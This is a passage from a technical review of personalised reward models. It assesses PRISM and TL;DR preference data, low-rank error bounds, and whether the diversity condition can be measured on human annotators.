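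Many PRISM pairs also have an answer that almost anybody would prefer. Liu and colleagues quote one in which a participant asked who the president of South Africa was. One model named Jacob Zuma and the other Cyril Ramaphosa, who was in office at the time, and the participant preferred the correct answer. A good common model predicts comparisons between strong and weak models well, but these comparisons reveal little about personal taste.

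On TL;DR, LoRe and *PAL* clearly beat both common rewards, but it is unclear whether this reflects real people's tastes. Rezk and colleagues describe this dataset's preferences as binary and stylistic. *PAL* reached 87% with a network of only 135 million parameters, whereas no method tested by Bose and colleagues exceeded 67% on TL;DR. The labels may come from a modified version of the dataset, like the one with two artificial groups in the original *PAL* experiment.

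A reward that predicts choices well also does not necessarily lead to better responses. Rezk and colleagues used each reward to guide a language model's writing and found that accuracy on choices was only weakly related to how well the guided model ranked responses. In another test, where the models wrote titles in the style of particular researchers, rewards whose accuracies differed by 20 points led to titles of almost the same quality. With a 7-billion-parameter model, placing a person's past examples in the input worked better than any personalised reward.

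### Comparisons per person and the error bounds

The human datasets fall short of the bounds' requirements in different ways. The table shows the two-term rate for the subspace error, with d = 4,096, r = 8 and all constants set to 1. The largest possible error is 1, so a figure above 1 means the bound guarantees nothing.

| Dataset | Training annotators | Comparisons per annotator | Total comparisons | Bound on the subspace error |
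|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, as used for LoRe | 643 | 3.8 | 2,500 | 8.9 |
| PRISM, as used by Rezk and colleagues | 1,232 | 22 | 27,000 | 1.8 |
| TL;DR, as used for LoRe | 20 | 150 | 3,000 | 4.1 |
| TL;DR, as used by Rezk and colleagues | 10 | 2,097 | 21,000 | 1.3 |
| TL;DR, all labels from 40 workers | 40 | 4,000 | 160,000 | 0.5 |

Using a smaller network would lower the bound. The smallest feature dimension that Liu and colleagues list is 768, for GPT-2 small and T5-base. At that dimension, the bound for the larger PRISM dataset falls to about 0.8, which is still nearly uninformative. These figures also assume that feature differences are Gaussian and that all eight directions are well represented.

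These datasets are further from meeting the requirements of the joint-likelihood theorem of Zhong and colleagues. PRISM has more than the roughly 530 annotators needed for the theorem's bound to improve on separate fits, but it has only 22 comparisons per annotator, about 1,900 times fewer than the 40,960 in the earlier example. The TL;DR workers average about as many comparisons as there are features, but there are only 40 of them.

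An analyst could still use the full TL;DR data for a better test of rank than the published ones, by fitting models of rank 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 to all the training labels and plotting their accuracy on held-out choices. With about 2,000 training comparisons per worker, the n/5 limit would be 400 directions, so a plateau at a small rank would be harder to attribute to noise in the personal coefficients. The test would still provide little evidence about people in general, because the preferences of 40 workers span at most 40 dimensions and the workers with the most labels rarely disagree with the majority.

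### The diversity condition remains unmeasured

None of these studies measures the diversity condition on human data. Kang calculates a diagnostic for the decision-relevant version, but only in a simulation where the true heads are known. The diagnostic takes the 10% of cases where a user's best and second-best responses are closest in reward, and averages how much the gap between the two responses varies across users. The result was 17.46, which Kang takes as confirmation that the condition holds.

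This diagnostic sums variation over all directions, so it can be large even if one direction has no variation. At least one direction must have none in the covariance matrix that Kang uses, because the simulation has ten users and ten dimensions, and subtracting the average from ten vectors leaves at most nine independent directions. The diversity condition does not subtract the average, so it may still hold in the simulation, but the diagnostic does not show that it does.

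With real people, an analyst would have to estimate the heads, and noise makes the estimates look more diverse than the true heads. Suppose r = 8 and everyone has the same reward, so seven of the eight eigenvalues in the diversity condition are zero. With 22 comparisons per person, estimation noise raises each of those seven to about 5/22 = 0.23, which is more than the 0.125 that each eigenvalue would have in a perfectly diverse population.

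Multiplying averages from two halves of each person's comparisons, as Niu and colleagues do, would avoid this bias. With 1,232 people and 11 comparisons in each half, the remaining noise in each entry of the 8 × 8 matrix would be about 0.02, after rescaling the averages to match the heads. PRISM may therefore have enough people to roughly measure diversity within a known subspace, even though it has too few comparisons to learn most individual heads. But the subspace is unknown, and an estimate of it from the same data is likely to miss the directions that few people care about.
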